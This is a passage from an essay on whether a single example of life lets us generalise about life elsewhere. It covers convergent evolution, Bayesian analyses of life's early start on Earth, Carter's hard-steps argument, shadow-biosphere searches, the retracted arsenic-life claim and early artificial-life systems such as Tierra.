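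Mariscal's test can also help judge newer proposals. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) suggests that the particular biological networks on Earth, such as those linking genes or species, may be peculiar to this planet, while their statistical organisation is likely to be universal. It argues that certain arrangements are both ubiquitous and unavoidable for performing certain functions. By Mariscal's standard, only the claim that they are unavoidable matters. Finding an arrangement everywhere on Earth is weak evidence that it is universal, because related organisms could have inherited it, but a proof that no other arrangement would work would be strong evidence.

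### Mariscal's reply about the zebras

Cleland compares biologists to a zoologist who has seen only zebras and wants to know what mammals are. Mariscal replies that many scientists would find mammary glands interesting because half the zebras had them and the other half had different but complementary traits.

He also thinks the comparison is unfair. Mammals are united only by common ancestry, so there is no reason why general principles should apply only to them. Someone who studied zebras could work out that their vision is an adaptation, that they get their energy from grass, and why their four legs are roughly the same length. That person could then expect similar adaptations in similar creatures under similar pressures, whether or not they were mammals.

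This is a good answer to anyone who says that one example teaches nothing. Mariscal's second argument against that view concerns food chains. Large predators are rare compared with plants because organisms use up energy at each step of the chain, leaving less for the next. Someone who thinks this is only a local fact about Earth would have to explain every instance of it without mentioning thermodynamics or evolution.

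But the reply doesn't give Cleland what she asked for. Her zoologist wanted to know what mammals are, but Mariscal's learns about large grazing animals. He more or less concedes this when he says that justified inferences may not match the generalisations people had hoped for. His complaint about mammals also fits poorly with his and Doolittle's description of known life as a single lineage, which makes mammals a fairly good comparison.

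A more serious difficulty is that the test works only if people notice every assumption a claim depends on. For instance, Mariscal includes evolution among the general principles, but biologists learned about evolution from Earth. Cleland argues that early microbes exchanged genes so freely that Darwinian competition may have come later. Mariscal answers that current theory doesn't require competition, since natural selection can also favour cooperation. He seems to be right, and anything that meets the conditions for natural selection should evolve by it on any planet. But it is hard to judge whether everything worth calling life meets those conditions, because all the life we have seen does.

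### Convergent evolution as a set of experiments

Researchers can check some of these claims against cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features that their common ancestor lacked. For example, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs both evolved flippers. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue that such cases can serve as natural experiments, in which researchers compare outcomes that arose without their intervention.

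The trials bear on a dispute about how much of evolution is luck. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, when most of the main animal groups appeared. He thought chance had largely decided which early animals survived, so a replay would produce radically different life. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, holds that evolution is "remarkably predictable" and that biologists should look for a general explanation of why convergence is so common.

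Camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto light-sensitive cells, are one of the best cases for Conway Morris's side. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* notes that vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, evolved them independently. Powell and Mariscal add cases among the relatives of jellyfish and even among single-celled organisms. Nothing about the design seems peculiar to Earth, since the laws of optics are the same everywhere and organisms have made transparent lenses out of several different proteins.

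The main objection is that these lineages are still related. A gene called Pax-6 starts eye development in animals as different as insects and people, and their common ancestor probably already had light-sensitive cells. Evolution may repeat itself because related organisms inherit the same genes and types of cells, in which case the repeated results are not independent evidence of a general principle.

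Powell and Mariscal call repeated evolution "Gouldian repetition" when it depends on inherited biology that could easily have been different. Stickleback fish in separate glacial lakes, for example, have repeatedly lost the armour around their pelvic fins through deactivation of the same gene. This helps predict how sticklebacks in other lakes will evolve, but it is hardly evidence about life on other planets. The number of repetitions can therefore mislead. Insects and spiders have evolved to resemble ants more than 70 times, but this could not happen on a planet without ants. Vessels for carrying water have evolved in far fewer lineages, yet they are a better guide to life elsewhere because the physics of water flow is the same on every planet.

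In the case of eyes, Powell and Mariscal think the objection only partly succeeds. Experiments show that the gene Pax-6 doesn't determine the particular structures that make these eyes alike. The light-sensitive cells are more of a problem, since they may have evolved only once. If that was a fluke, complex eyes can be expected only where the same fluke has happened. The evidence therefore supports the claim that animals with light-sensitive cells tend to evolve complex eyes at some point, but it can't show that alien organisms would have such cells.

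Independence is probably a matter of degree. In *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, Allard and Kumar describe genetic convergence ranging from identical substitutions in a protein to different changes in corresponding genes.

About 70 lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved a lens. Powell and Mariscal argue that this doesn't make eyes an unlikely outcome in the sense that matters to Gould's thesis, which is about whether an outcome would appear at all in another history of life, not how many lineages would reach it. An outcome that is unlikely in any one lineage becomes likely across enough of them. If each of 70 independent lineages had only a 5% chance of evolving a lens, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%.

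Gould's view also allows for more repetition than some of his critics think. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* contrasts that view with the present knowledge that evolution repeats itself. But Gould expected repetition among organisms that share ways of developing, and he accepted that physics limits their general form. George McGhee, who catalogued cases of convergence, predicted that any large, fast swimmers in Europa's ocean would have streamlined bodies and look much like sharks or porpoises. Gould could have agreed about the streamlining, which follows from the drag of water, but streamlined animals need not look much like sharks, since squid are streamlined and otherwise look little like them.

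The predictions most likely to hold on other planets tend to be vague, and many of the detailed ones depend on body plans peculiar to Earth. The prediction that camera eyes will evolve is unusual because it is fairly specific and could plausibly hold elsewhere. But Powell and Mariscal say nobody can be certain without data from beyond Earth, because some unnoticed shared inheritance might explain why camera eyes evolved repeatedly on Earth.

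### Whether to presume that Earth's life is typical

In *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle*, von Hegner (2024) recommends presuming that life on Earth is typical, which would be a quicker way to reach conclusions about life elsewhere. Under the Copernican principle, the Earth has no specially favoured position in the universe. Von Hegner argues that people who warn against generalising from Earth are the ones treating it as special, because they implicitly assume that its life is unusual.

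That misdescribes most of the critics. Cleland says that nobody knows whether life elsewhere is different, and declining to assume that something is typical is not the same as assuming it is rare.

Von Hegner also imagines that life exists on 100 million worlds in the galaxy and comes in four fundamentally different forms, found on 80, 10, 6 and 4 million worlds. One of these worlds picked at random would have an 80% chance of having the most common form, so it is sensible to bet that Earth has it.

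The 80% comes entirely from the first number, which von Hegner admits is arbitrary. If the four forms occupied 40, 30, 20 and 10 million worlds, Earth would still be more likely to have the most common form than any other single form, but the chance that it had one of the other three would be 60%. The argument doesn't support von Hegner's step from "most numerous" to "the majority" of life elsewhere.

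In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show how to calculate how much a single case should change a probability. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell without learning the population of any country. She wants to know whether Wales has more people than the United States. Let f be the Welsh share of the two populations combined, and suppose she starts by considering every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her chance of being Welsh is f, so once she accounts for her birthplace, she should give each value a weight of 2f. The total weight above f = 1/2 is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, so her probability that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

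One observation therefore modestly favours the view that one's own group is large. (Alice would also be wrong, since the United States has roughly a hundred times as many people as Wales.) The same method applies to von Hegner's four forms of life if every way of dividing the inhabited worlds among them is equally likely beforehand. Observing Earth's form then raises the probability that it occupies more than half of those worlds from 12.5% to about 31%, so it is probably still in the minority.

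These figures also depend on the assumption that Earth is a random pick from the inhabited worlds. It may not be, because observers can find themselves only on worlds where observers are possible.

Von Hegner's better argument is about chemistry. He suggests that bacteria and archaea are so simple that life of their kind probably arises more easily than any other. If true, this would support the presumption, but it needs evidence about how life begins. Modern bacteria are the product of a great deal of evolution, and even LUCA seems to have had thousands of proteins, so bacteria are only relatively simple. Von Hegner calls the principle a heuristic, meaning a working assumption, and acknowledges that no data yet show whether Earth's life is typical or rare.

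### What a second example would add

A second example of life might not settle these arguments. Hermida (2021) points out in *Natural Selection of Independently Originated Life Clades* that it would only raise the sample from one to two, so biologists still couldn't claim that features shared by both examples were universal. She agrees, though, that the discovery would be a huge step towards a theory of life.

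Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula from probability theory, gives a rough idea of how much could be learned from a second example of life that matched the first. Suppose nobody knows beforehand how common some feature is among independent forms of life. After one form with the feature, the probability that the next will have it is 2/3. After two, it rises only to 3/4. A second form without the feature would be far more informative, because it would show that life can exist without it.

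Mariscal's test helps identify which comparisons would matter. If microbes on Mars used Earth's genetic code, biologists should suspect shared ancestry before a universal law. If the microbes stored hereditary information in a different set of molecular letters, that would support the argument about copying errors. If Martian organisms had evolved complex bodies without digital heredity, the argument would have a false assumption, and biologists could look for it.

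Hermida thinks biologists can theorise about life elsewhere before they discover any. She proposes that natural selection acts on whole families of life, each consisting of all the descendants of one origin. Families that spread to several planets are less likely to die out, so over time there should be fewer families, occupying more planets. Her argument relies on general principles, as Mariscal recommends, but it also assumes that life starts in many places and sometimes travels between them. Testing her prediction would require far more than two examples of life.

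## What one early origin says about how common life is

A second form of life would help show whether life arises easily. Many astrobiologists think Earth already offers a clue, because life seems to have appeared soon after the planet became habitable. Mineral grains indicate that Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed microfossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and zircon crystals from 4.1 billion years ago contain carbon that may have come from organisms. If Moody and colleagues are right that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, life took no more than about 200 million years to begin.

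In *Origins of Life*, Walker sets out the usual inference that since life began on Earth almost as soon as it could, it is probably common on similar planets. The geologist Abigail Allwood, commenting on 3.7-billion-year-old mounds that microbes seem to have built in Greenland, wrote that life "is not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing".

### Why an early start is weaker evidence than it looks

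If a bus comes within a minute of your reaching the stop, you can reasonably guess that buses are frequent. But if you ask only the people who reached a nine o'clock meeting on time, they might all say that their bus came early even if buses were rare and irregular, because anyone whose bus came late missed the meeting.

Life's early start on Earth may reflect a selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers are possible. On Earth it took about four billion years to get from the first organisms to people who wonder how life began. If evolution always needs about that long, no observers can exist on a planet of Earth's age where life started late. Observers on a planet that old will therefore find that life started early there, whether life usually starts quickly or hardly ever starts at all.

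The selection effect weakens the evidence without removing it, and a simple model shows how much is left. Suppose life arises on a habitable planet at a constant average rate of r times per billion years. The chance that it has not started by time t is exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function, so the chance that it has started is 1 − exp(−rt). Suppose also that life must start before a deadline T if observers are to exist by now. Among the planets that meet the deadline, the share on which life had started by the earlier time t is

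(1 − exp(−rt)) / (1 − exp(−rT))

Say that evolution needs at least 3 billion years to produce observers, and that Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion. The deadline T is then 1.5 billion years. If life had started by t = 0.3 billion years, the formula gives these results:

| Average wait for life to start | Rate r per billion years | Chance of a start within 0.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|
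| 100 million years | 10 | 95% |
| 1 billion years | 1 | 33% |
| 10 billion years | 0.1 | 21% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.001 | 20% |

If life arises quickly, nearly every planet where it starts by the 1.5-billion-year deadline (T) has it within the first 0.3 billion years (t), so the chance of an early start approaches 1. If life arises slowly, most planets never have any. On the few where it starts by the deadline, it is about equally likely to have started at any moment before then, so the chance of an early start is t/T, or 20%. An early start therefore favours "fast" over "slow" by at most T/t, which here is 5 to 1.

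An early start would raise someone's confidence that life arises quickly from 50% to about 83%. But the last two rows of the table are nearly identical, and any further rows would be too. An early start can't distinguish an average wait of a trillion years from one of a trillion trillion, so it can't rule out that Earth has the only life in the galaxy.

### How the answer depends on the prior

Spiegel and Turner (2011) introduced this formula in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* and tried it with several sets of dates. On their optimistic dates, life started within 0.2 billion years and had a deadline of 3 billion, which gives odds of 15 to 1. On their conservative dates, life started within 0.8 billion years and had a deadline of only 0.9 billion, so the odds fall to 1.1 to 1 and the early start provides almost no evidence about how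 common life is. They could get 300 to 1 only by assuming that life began within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence. By one statistical convention, odds below 10 to 1 are not strong evidence for either hypothesis.

How confident someone should be after considering life's early start also depends on their prior, the probability they gave to each possible rate beforehand. Spiegel and Turner compared three priors that might each seem open-minded. The first treats all rates up to 1,000 per billion years as equally likely, which puts 99.9% of the probability on rates above one per billion years. The second treats all average waits from a million years to a trillion as equally likely, which puts 99.9% of the probability on waits of more than a billion years. Either prior almost entirely determines the conclusion.

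They preferred a third prior, which gives the same probability to each tenfold range of rates and so favors no particular order of magnitude. With rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years and the optimistic dates, the early start lowers the probability that the rate is below one per billion years from 50% to about 12%. This favors life being common, but the size of the drop depends on the lower limit of the range. If the range extends down to 10⁻²² per billion years, which would mean roughly one origin in the observable universe, the same probability starts at 88%, and by the formula above the early start lowers it only to around 40%.

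In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start on Earth that life is unlikely to be rare on Earth-like planets. Spiegel and Turner showed that the 2002 method implicitly treated every probability of life arising in the first billion years as equally likely, and that this assumption produced most of the result. Brewer had already made the same criticism in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008).

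### Kipping's odds

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoided the dispute over priors by asking only how strongly the dates favour one of two hypotheses over the other: that life usually arises very quickly, or that it usually arises very slowly. He also dropped the fixed deadline and modelled the evolution of intelligence as a second random process with its own unknown rate. In his model, both processes have to finish while Earth is still fit for complex life.

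Let H be the length of that habitable period. Kipping put it at about 5.3 billion years, counting the 4.4 billion since the oceans formed and the 0.9 billion left before the brightening Sun leaves plants without enough carbon dioxide. He showed that if life started within time t, the odds favour "fast" by at least H/2t, however quickly or slowly intelligence tends to evolve. The factor of 2 comes from the selection effect. If life and intelligence both tend to arise slowly, an early start leaves more time for intelligence to evolve, so very early starts are about twice as common on planets with observers as they would be if starting times were spread evenly across H.

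The Australian microfossils put t at about 0.94 billion years, which gives odds of 2.8 to 1. The carbon in the zircons lowers t to 0.3 billion years and raises the odds to 8.7 to 1. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses the new date for LUCA, which lowers t to about 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the 10-to-1 threshold for the first time. The odds stay at 10 to 1 or better even if a forgotten civilisation lived 535 million years ago, at the start of complex animal life.

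The date of LUCA is the least secure number, and Kipping warns that it may not stand up to scrutiny. Its 95% range extends to about 4.09 billion years ago, and that date would bring the odds back to around 8 to 1.

The 13 to 1 odds are also a minimum only within the model. They hold for every rate at which intelligence might evolve, but the model assumes that it can evolve at any moment after life begins. If evolution needed at least 3 billion years, as in the earlier example, the timing could vary over only about 2.3 of the 5.3 billion years, and the same reasoning would give odds of less than 6 to 1. Nobody knows whether evolution needs a minimum time, so it seems safer to treat 13 to 1 as a favourable estimate than as the lowest possible odds.

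Brewer and colleagues show that the formulas in this literature are compatible because they use different parts of the evidence. Brewer's 2008 formula uses the date when life began, and Kipping's also uses the date when people appeared. Brewer and colleagues' new formula adds the fact that anyone exists, which matters only for rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. All three formulas are nearly flat across a wide range of low rates, and the paper concludes that life's early origin does not rule out the possibility that life is rare.

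This is consistent with Kipping. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance that life usually arises quickly should raise that to about 12% on evidence favoring it by 13 to 1. That is a large increase, but they should still think a slow origin much more likely.

### From Earth to the universe

Even if life starts quickly on planets like the early Earth, it may not be common in the universe. Kipping describes his result as a claim about what would happen if Earth's history ran again, and says that the conditions here might be unique. The number of inhabited planets depends on how often life starts on suitable planets and also on how many suitable planets there are, which we can't learn from fossils on Earth.

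Spiegel and Turner point out that the rate probably varies from planet to planet. This creates a second selection effect, because observers are more likely to find themselves on planets where life starts easily. Life may have started early on Earth because Earth is unusually favourable to it.

The large number of planets does not by itself mean that life is common. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, explain this with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. If you draw one ball at random and it is white, you have some reason to think white balls are common. But suppose you are asleep while someone draws ball after ball, and they wake you only when a white one appears. You were always going to see a white ball, so seeing one shows only that the urn contained at least one.

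The more suitable planets there are, the less one known example of life tells us about the chance of life on each. Balbi and Lingam calculated how low that chance could plausibly be, using a prior that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude. If the galaxy has only ten suitable planets, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance is above 1.5%. If it has ten million, the limit drops to about one in ten million, because life on one of so many planets would be unsurprising even if the chance on each were tiny.

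Some researchers think we can learn more than this from our existence. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, defend an argument by Daniel Whitmire about evidence that people already have. If a coin has landed heads ten times in a row, we should judge whether it is fair by asking how probable that result was before the tosses. The result is still evidence about the coin, even though it is now certain. Whitmire thinks the same applies to life on Earth, which was not certain before it happened.

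The coin seems a poor comparison, though, because the person tossing it would still have been there to see tails, while nobody would have been here to record a lifeless Earth.

Baak and Snoek's own calculation needs only the weaker premise that at least one civilisation exists. If a theory predicts an average of n civilisations able to communicate in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−n). This chance is below 5% when n is below about 0.051, so they reject any theory that predicts a smaller n. However, their method treats the observable universe as the whole universe, which makes the limit less secure. If the whole universe is large enough, civilisations will exist somewhere even when the average for a region the size of ours is tiny, and most of them will see no others.

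### What a second origin would change

Finding a second, independent origin of life would change our estimate of how common life is far more than dating the first origin more precisely. We would find ourselves on a planet with life whether life is common or rare. But as Walker notes in *Origins of Life*, we would be much more likely to find a separate origin on a neighboring planet if life is common.

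Spiegel and Turner worked out what would follow if we found that life had arisen independently on Mars within half a billion years. The chance of life arising there in that time is 1 − exp(−0.5r). Our existence doesn't depend on whether Mars ever had life, so this chance isn't divided by the chance of life starting before a deadline. When r is small, it is about 0.5r, so it keeps shrinking as r shrinks, whereas the chance of an early start on Earth levels off at t/T.

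Life on Mars would have been about 99% likely at a rate of ten origins per billion years, and about 0.05% likely at one per trillion years. Discovering life there would therefore favour the higher rate by about 2,000 to 1, compared with roughly 5 to 1 from the early start in the table above. It would count even more heavily against still lower rates, which Earth's early start can't rule out.

This assumes that microbes had not travelled between the planets and that life arises at a similar rate on both. A second origin on Earth would avoid the second assumption but leave open whether Earth is an unusually good place for life to start, so we would learn more about the universe from a second origin on another planet. Walker's other way to settle the question is a theory of how non-living matter becomes living, which would let scientists calculate the probability without waiting for a second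 case.

### Carter's improbable steps

Life could start easily and still rarely lead to intelligence. Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter made a more ambitious argument based on how late people appeared.

People evolved when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. These times are surprisingly close, because biological evolution and the ageing of stars seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred to think that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. In that case, most planets would run out of time before intelligence evolved, and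 the few that produced observers would tend to do so fairly late.

Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls a step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. Rolling two sixes in a row, for example, is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On planets where all n steps happen, the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period.

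Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. On that assumption, people arrived about halfway through the habitable period, which suggested one hard step or perhaps two. Later climate models left only about another billion habitable years, so people arrived about five-sixths of the way through, the fraction the formula gives for five steps. Carter settled on five or six. His candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, animals and human intelligence. Hard steps should also be spaced roughly evenly, and the later ones on his list fit this fairly well, at 0.6 to 1.3 billion years apart.

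If Carter is right, life's early start is weaker evidence than Kipping's figures suggest. Kipping treats everything between the first organisms and people as a single step. If five hard steps must follow the first organisms, a planet needs an early start even more to produce observers in time. Extending Kipping's calculation to include those steps lowers the 13-to-1 odds to about 5 to 1.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Biologists tend to think these steps were improbable because each seems to have happened only once, but each may also have happened at other times and left no trace. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired photosynthesis over a billion years ago by taking in bacteria. Biologists widely regarded this as a unique event until they recognised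 that the ancestors of an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would not know they had existed.

The first origin of life may also have prevented others. For instance, life probably had to begin in air without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air. So even if life on Earth began only once, that would not show that its origin was improbable.

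Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the history of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need more than half of today's level of oxygen, and Earth did not reliably have that much until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of its history had passed. This is a good answer to Carter, who wrote in 1983 that it was hard to think of anything that might have delayed us.

The rise of oxygen doesn't fully explain the coincidence, because organisms made the oxygen. Carter suggested in 2007 that its rise was either a hard step itself or the result of one. The coincidence also remains in oxygen's timing, since it is still unclear why oxygen took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to build up, when it might have taken a tenth as long or ten times as long. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but they say that nobody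 knows whether Earth's pace was typical, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter.

One proposed test doesn't depend on Earth's history. If the origin of life is a hard step, astronomers should rarely find gases made by organisms in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If the hard step is photosynthesis that releases oxygen, signs of simpler life could be common while oxygen-rich atmospheres are rare. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common too, especially on older planets.

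## Looking for, or making, a second kind of life on Earth

A second example of life might already exist on Earth. In 2005 Cleland and the biochemist Shelley Copley suggested that some microbes could descend from a separate origin of life and have gone unnoticed because biologists' methods work well only on familiar organisms. Researchers call these hypothetical microbes a shadow biosphere. Davies and Lineweaver (2005), in *Finding a second sample of life on earth*, estimated a significant likelihood that life had started here at least once more, and found it hard to rule out that descendants of that second origin are still alive. Their estimate depends partly on how soon life appeared once the planet was habitable, so it has the same weakness as other arguments from life's early start.

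Cleland (2019), in *A Shadow Biosphere*, says there is surprisingly little support for the common belief that all life on Earth has a single origin. Biologists have shown only that all known life does. The point is fair if their surveys can detect only relatives of known organisms.

### How biologists could have missed it

Most microbes look like small rods or spheres under a microscope, whatever they are made of. For decades, biologists classified archaea as bacteria, until Carl Woese and George Fox compared their ribosomal RNA in 1977. Growing a microbe in the laboratory gives chemists more to analyse, but Davies, Benner and colleagues (2009) estimate in *Signatures of a Shadow Biosphere* that less than 1% of microbes have been cultured and described. When a microbe fails to grow, biologists can't tell whether it has an unfamiliar biochemistry or only needs different conditions.

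Genetic surveys detect organisms without growing them. All known cells build proteins with structures called ribosomes, and the genes for ribosomal RNA contain stretches that have hardly changed since LUCA. Researchers add short pieces of DNA, called primers, that stick to these stretches. An enzyme then copies whatever lies between the primers until there is enough to read. If an organism has no ribosomes, or its genes use different chemical letters, the primers have nothing to stick to and the survey misses it.

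Primers can miss ordinary organisms too. In 2002 Karl Stetter's group described *Nanoarchaeum equitans*, a tiny archaeon that the supposedly universal primers had missed. The group noticed it only because they could see it on the surface of a larger microbe.

Researchers can also read all the DNA in a sample without primers. The geneticist Craig Venter's team found 6 million new genes in seawater this way. But as Zimmer wrote in Discover (2007), the technique identifies only DNA, so the same water could have been full of organisms with RNA genes.

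The obvious objection is that familiar microbes live almost everywhere with liquid water and usable energy, and should have eaten or outcompeted any rivals by now. Davies and colleagues reply that some places, such as high-pressure vents hotter than about 130°C, may be too harsh for familiar life. They also note that archaea and bacteria have coexisted for perhaps three billion years. Only archaea get their energy by making methane, even though bacteria seem to outcompete them in nearly every other niche.

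That shows coexistence is possible, but archaea and bacteria are two branches of the same family, so it is weak evidence about whether an unrelated family would have survived. Shadow microbes would probably also have to be rare or secluded. If they were common, chemists might have noticed their unusual molecules, though much of the organic matter in soil and seawater is still unidentified.

### Arsenic in Mono Lake

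One of Davies's co-authors, Felisa Wolfe-Simon, was interested in microbes that might use arsenic where other organisms use phosphorus. Arsenic is directly below phosphorus in the periodic table and behaves similarly. It is poisonous partly because some of a cell's reactions take up arsenate (arsenic bound to oxygen) in place of phosphate. Phosphate links the units of DNA into a chain. According to the 2009 paper, arsenic was unlikely to replace phosphorus entirely in DNA, because bonds between arsenic and oxygen break too easily. The paper still recommended looking in places with a lot of arsenic, such as Mono Lake in California.

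Wolfe-Simon, Switzer Blum and colleagues (2010), in *A bacterium that can grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus*, reported finding such a microbe there. They put mud from the lake into a liquid containing sugar, vitamins and arsenate but no added phosphate, then repeatedly diluted the culture and raised the arsenate, and isolated a strain called GFAJ-1. Its numbers rose more than 20-fold in six days with arsenate, but it didn't grow when both arsenate and phosphate were missing. The cells contained about 0.02% phosphorus by dry weight, whereas a typical bacterium needs 1 to 3%. The team also found arsenic in DNA extracted from the cells, and X-ray measurements suggested that arsenic was in the positions phosphorus normally occupies.

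Even if this had been right, GFAJ-1 would not have been a second example of life. Its ribosomal RNA placed it in a known family of bacteria, so it descends from LUCA like all other known life. It would still have been important as a counterexample to the claim that all life needs phosphorus for its DNA.

However, impurities in the other ingredients supplied the liquid with about 3 micromoles of phosphate per litre. Wolfe-Simon's team thought this was too little to support growth, because cultures in the same liquid without arsenate hadn't grown. Critics thought it was enough for a bacterium good at scavenging phosphate.

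Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012), in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, obtained the strain from Wolfe-Simon's team and tested both claims. They couldn't grow it in the original recipe, even with plenty of phosphate, until they added a little of the amino acid glutamate. It then grew well, and it grew without arsenate at every phosphate level they tried.

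They then looked for arsenic in the DNA. Wolfe-Simon's measurements implied that arsenic had replaced about 4% of the phosphorus, or roughly one link in every 25. Arsenic links should break quickly in water and leave the DNA in tiny fragments, but the purified DNA stayed in pieces more than 30,000 letters long, and two months in a refrigerator made little difference. Washing the DNA with water removed most of the arsenic, which suggested that the arsenic had come from the liquid around the cells. After further purification, they detected no arsenic bound into the DNA, with a detection limit of about 0.1%.

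A second team, led by Tobias Erb and Julia Vorholt, reached the same conclusion using very pure chemicals. *Indispensable or toxic?* (Huertas and Michán, 2012) reports that the team did find arsenate attached to sugars, but showed that these compounds form without help from the cell. It also describes a GFAJ-1 protein that binds phosphate about 4,500 times more readily than arsenate, which makes the bacterium remarkable for its ability to keep arsenic out.

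The 2009 paper had proposed a sensible test, lowering the arsenic to see whether growth fell. GFAJ-1 passed that test in the first experiment, in 2010, but the result was misleading. Reaves and colleagues don't know why it passed, but they suggest that the original arsenate may have contained an impurity that fed the bacteria, as glutamate did in their own experiments.

*Science*, which had published the claim, retracted it in July 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the journal now retracts papers whose experiments don't support their main conclusions, even if, as in this case, the editors found no fraud. In a separate blog post, the editors attributed the results to contamination. Most of the authors objected, stood by their data and wrote that disputes over conclusions are a normal part of science. One of them,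 Ariel Anbar, said they had dealt with the contamination argument in 2011. Bruce Alberts, who edited the journal when the paper came out, asked why they hadn't done the obvious experiments in the years since.

Alberts's question is hard to answer, but the retraction added no new evidence. The case against arsenic in GFAJ-1's DNA was already about as strong in 2012.

### What a failed search shows

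The claim about GFAJ-1 was easy to test because it was about a particular organism and a particular chemical. The general shadow biosphere hypothesis doesn't specify either, so whenever a search fails, someone can suggest that the microbes have a different chemistry or live somewhere else.

A simple formula shows how much a failure should count. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability p, and a search would find shadow microbes with probability d if they existed. After the search fails, the probability should be

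p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the prior probability p that a second kind of life exists on Earth is 10%, and a search with a 5% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9.5%. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting it, the probability falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the chance of detection, d, for organisms of unknown chemistry, but it seems small for most of the work biologists have done so far, since they were looking for something else.

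More specific versions of the hypothesis can be tested. Familiar life probably stops at about 130°C. Davies and colleagues suggest looking for a gap in temperature, such as no life between 130°C and 150°C but signs of it between 150°C and 180°C. That would be strong evidence of a different kind of organism. Another possibility is microbes made of mirror-image molecules, but familiar microbes make some mirror-image amino acids, so finding a few wouldn't be enough to show a second kind of life. In the driest part of Chile's Atacama Desert, researchers looked for unexplained cycling of carbon and found none, though this result doesn't rule out microbes that live extremely slowly.

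Cleland and her co-authors recommend searching more broadly for anomalies. Their example is desert varnish, a dark coating on rocks that contains far more manganese than the rocks do. In 2009 nobody could explain where the manganese came from. In 2021 Usha Lingappa and colleagues proposed an ordinary biological explanation. Cyanobacteria in the varnish store large amounts of manganese, apparently as protection against sunlight, and leave it behind when they die. Anomalies are a reasonable place to look, but most will probably have similar explanations.

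Anyone who found strange microbes would still have to show that the microbes had a separate origin. Biologists suspect that the genetic code once used two-letter codons instead of three-letter ones. A microbe that still used the older code would belong to a very early branch of the known tree of life. So would a survivor from a time when organisms used RNA in place of both DNA and proteins. Mirror-image life would be better evidence of a separate origin, because it is hard to see how one ancestor could have given rise to both forms. Convergent evolution might also have made two families with separate origins look alike.

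A second origin of life on Earth would be strong evidence that life starts easily. But even a perfect search that found nothing wouldn't show that life had started only once, because other lineages could have died out.

Davies and colleagues think a search is worthwhile anyway, because it may turn up exotic forms of familiar life. Biologists keep finding these. In 2025 a team studying marine plankton described *Sukunaarchaeum*, an archaeon with a genome of only 238,000 letters and almost no recognisable genes for metabolism.

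### Programs and robots that copy themselves

Researchers might be able to make a second kind of life even if they can't find one. Christopher Langton, who organised the first workshop on artificial life in 1987, wanted biologists to study "life as it could be" as well as life as we know it. He thought that whether something was alive depended on how it was organised, whatever it was made of. If so, a process inside a computer could be alive, and researchers could make as many examples as they liked.

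Early artificial self-copiers were deliberately designed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern on a grid that could build a copy of itself, and how Langton later did the same with a simple loop. Both did little beyond what their designers had planned.

Around 1990, Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which computer programs evolved. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and released it into a computer's memory. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and random changes altered some of them. Before long, programs of about 45 instructions appeared that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs evolved resistance to these parasites, and some took over the parasites' processor time. *Self-replication and Computational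 Universality* (2025) notes that symbiosis also appeared. Ray regarded Tierra as an instance of life, not a model of it.

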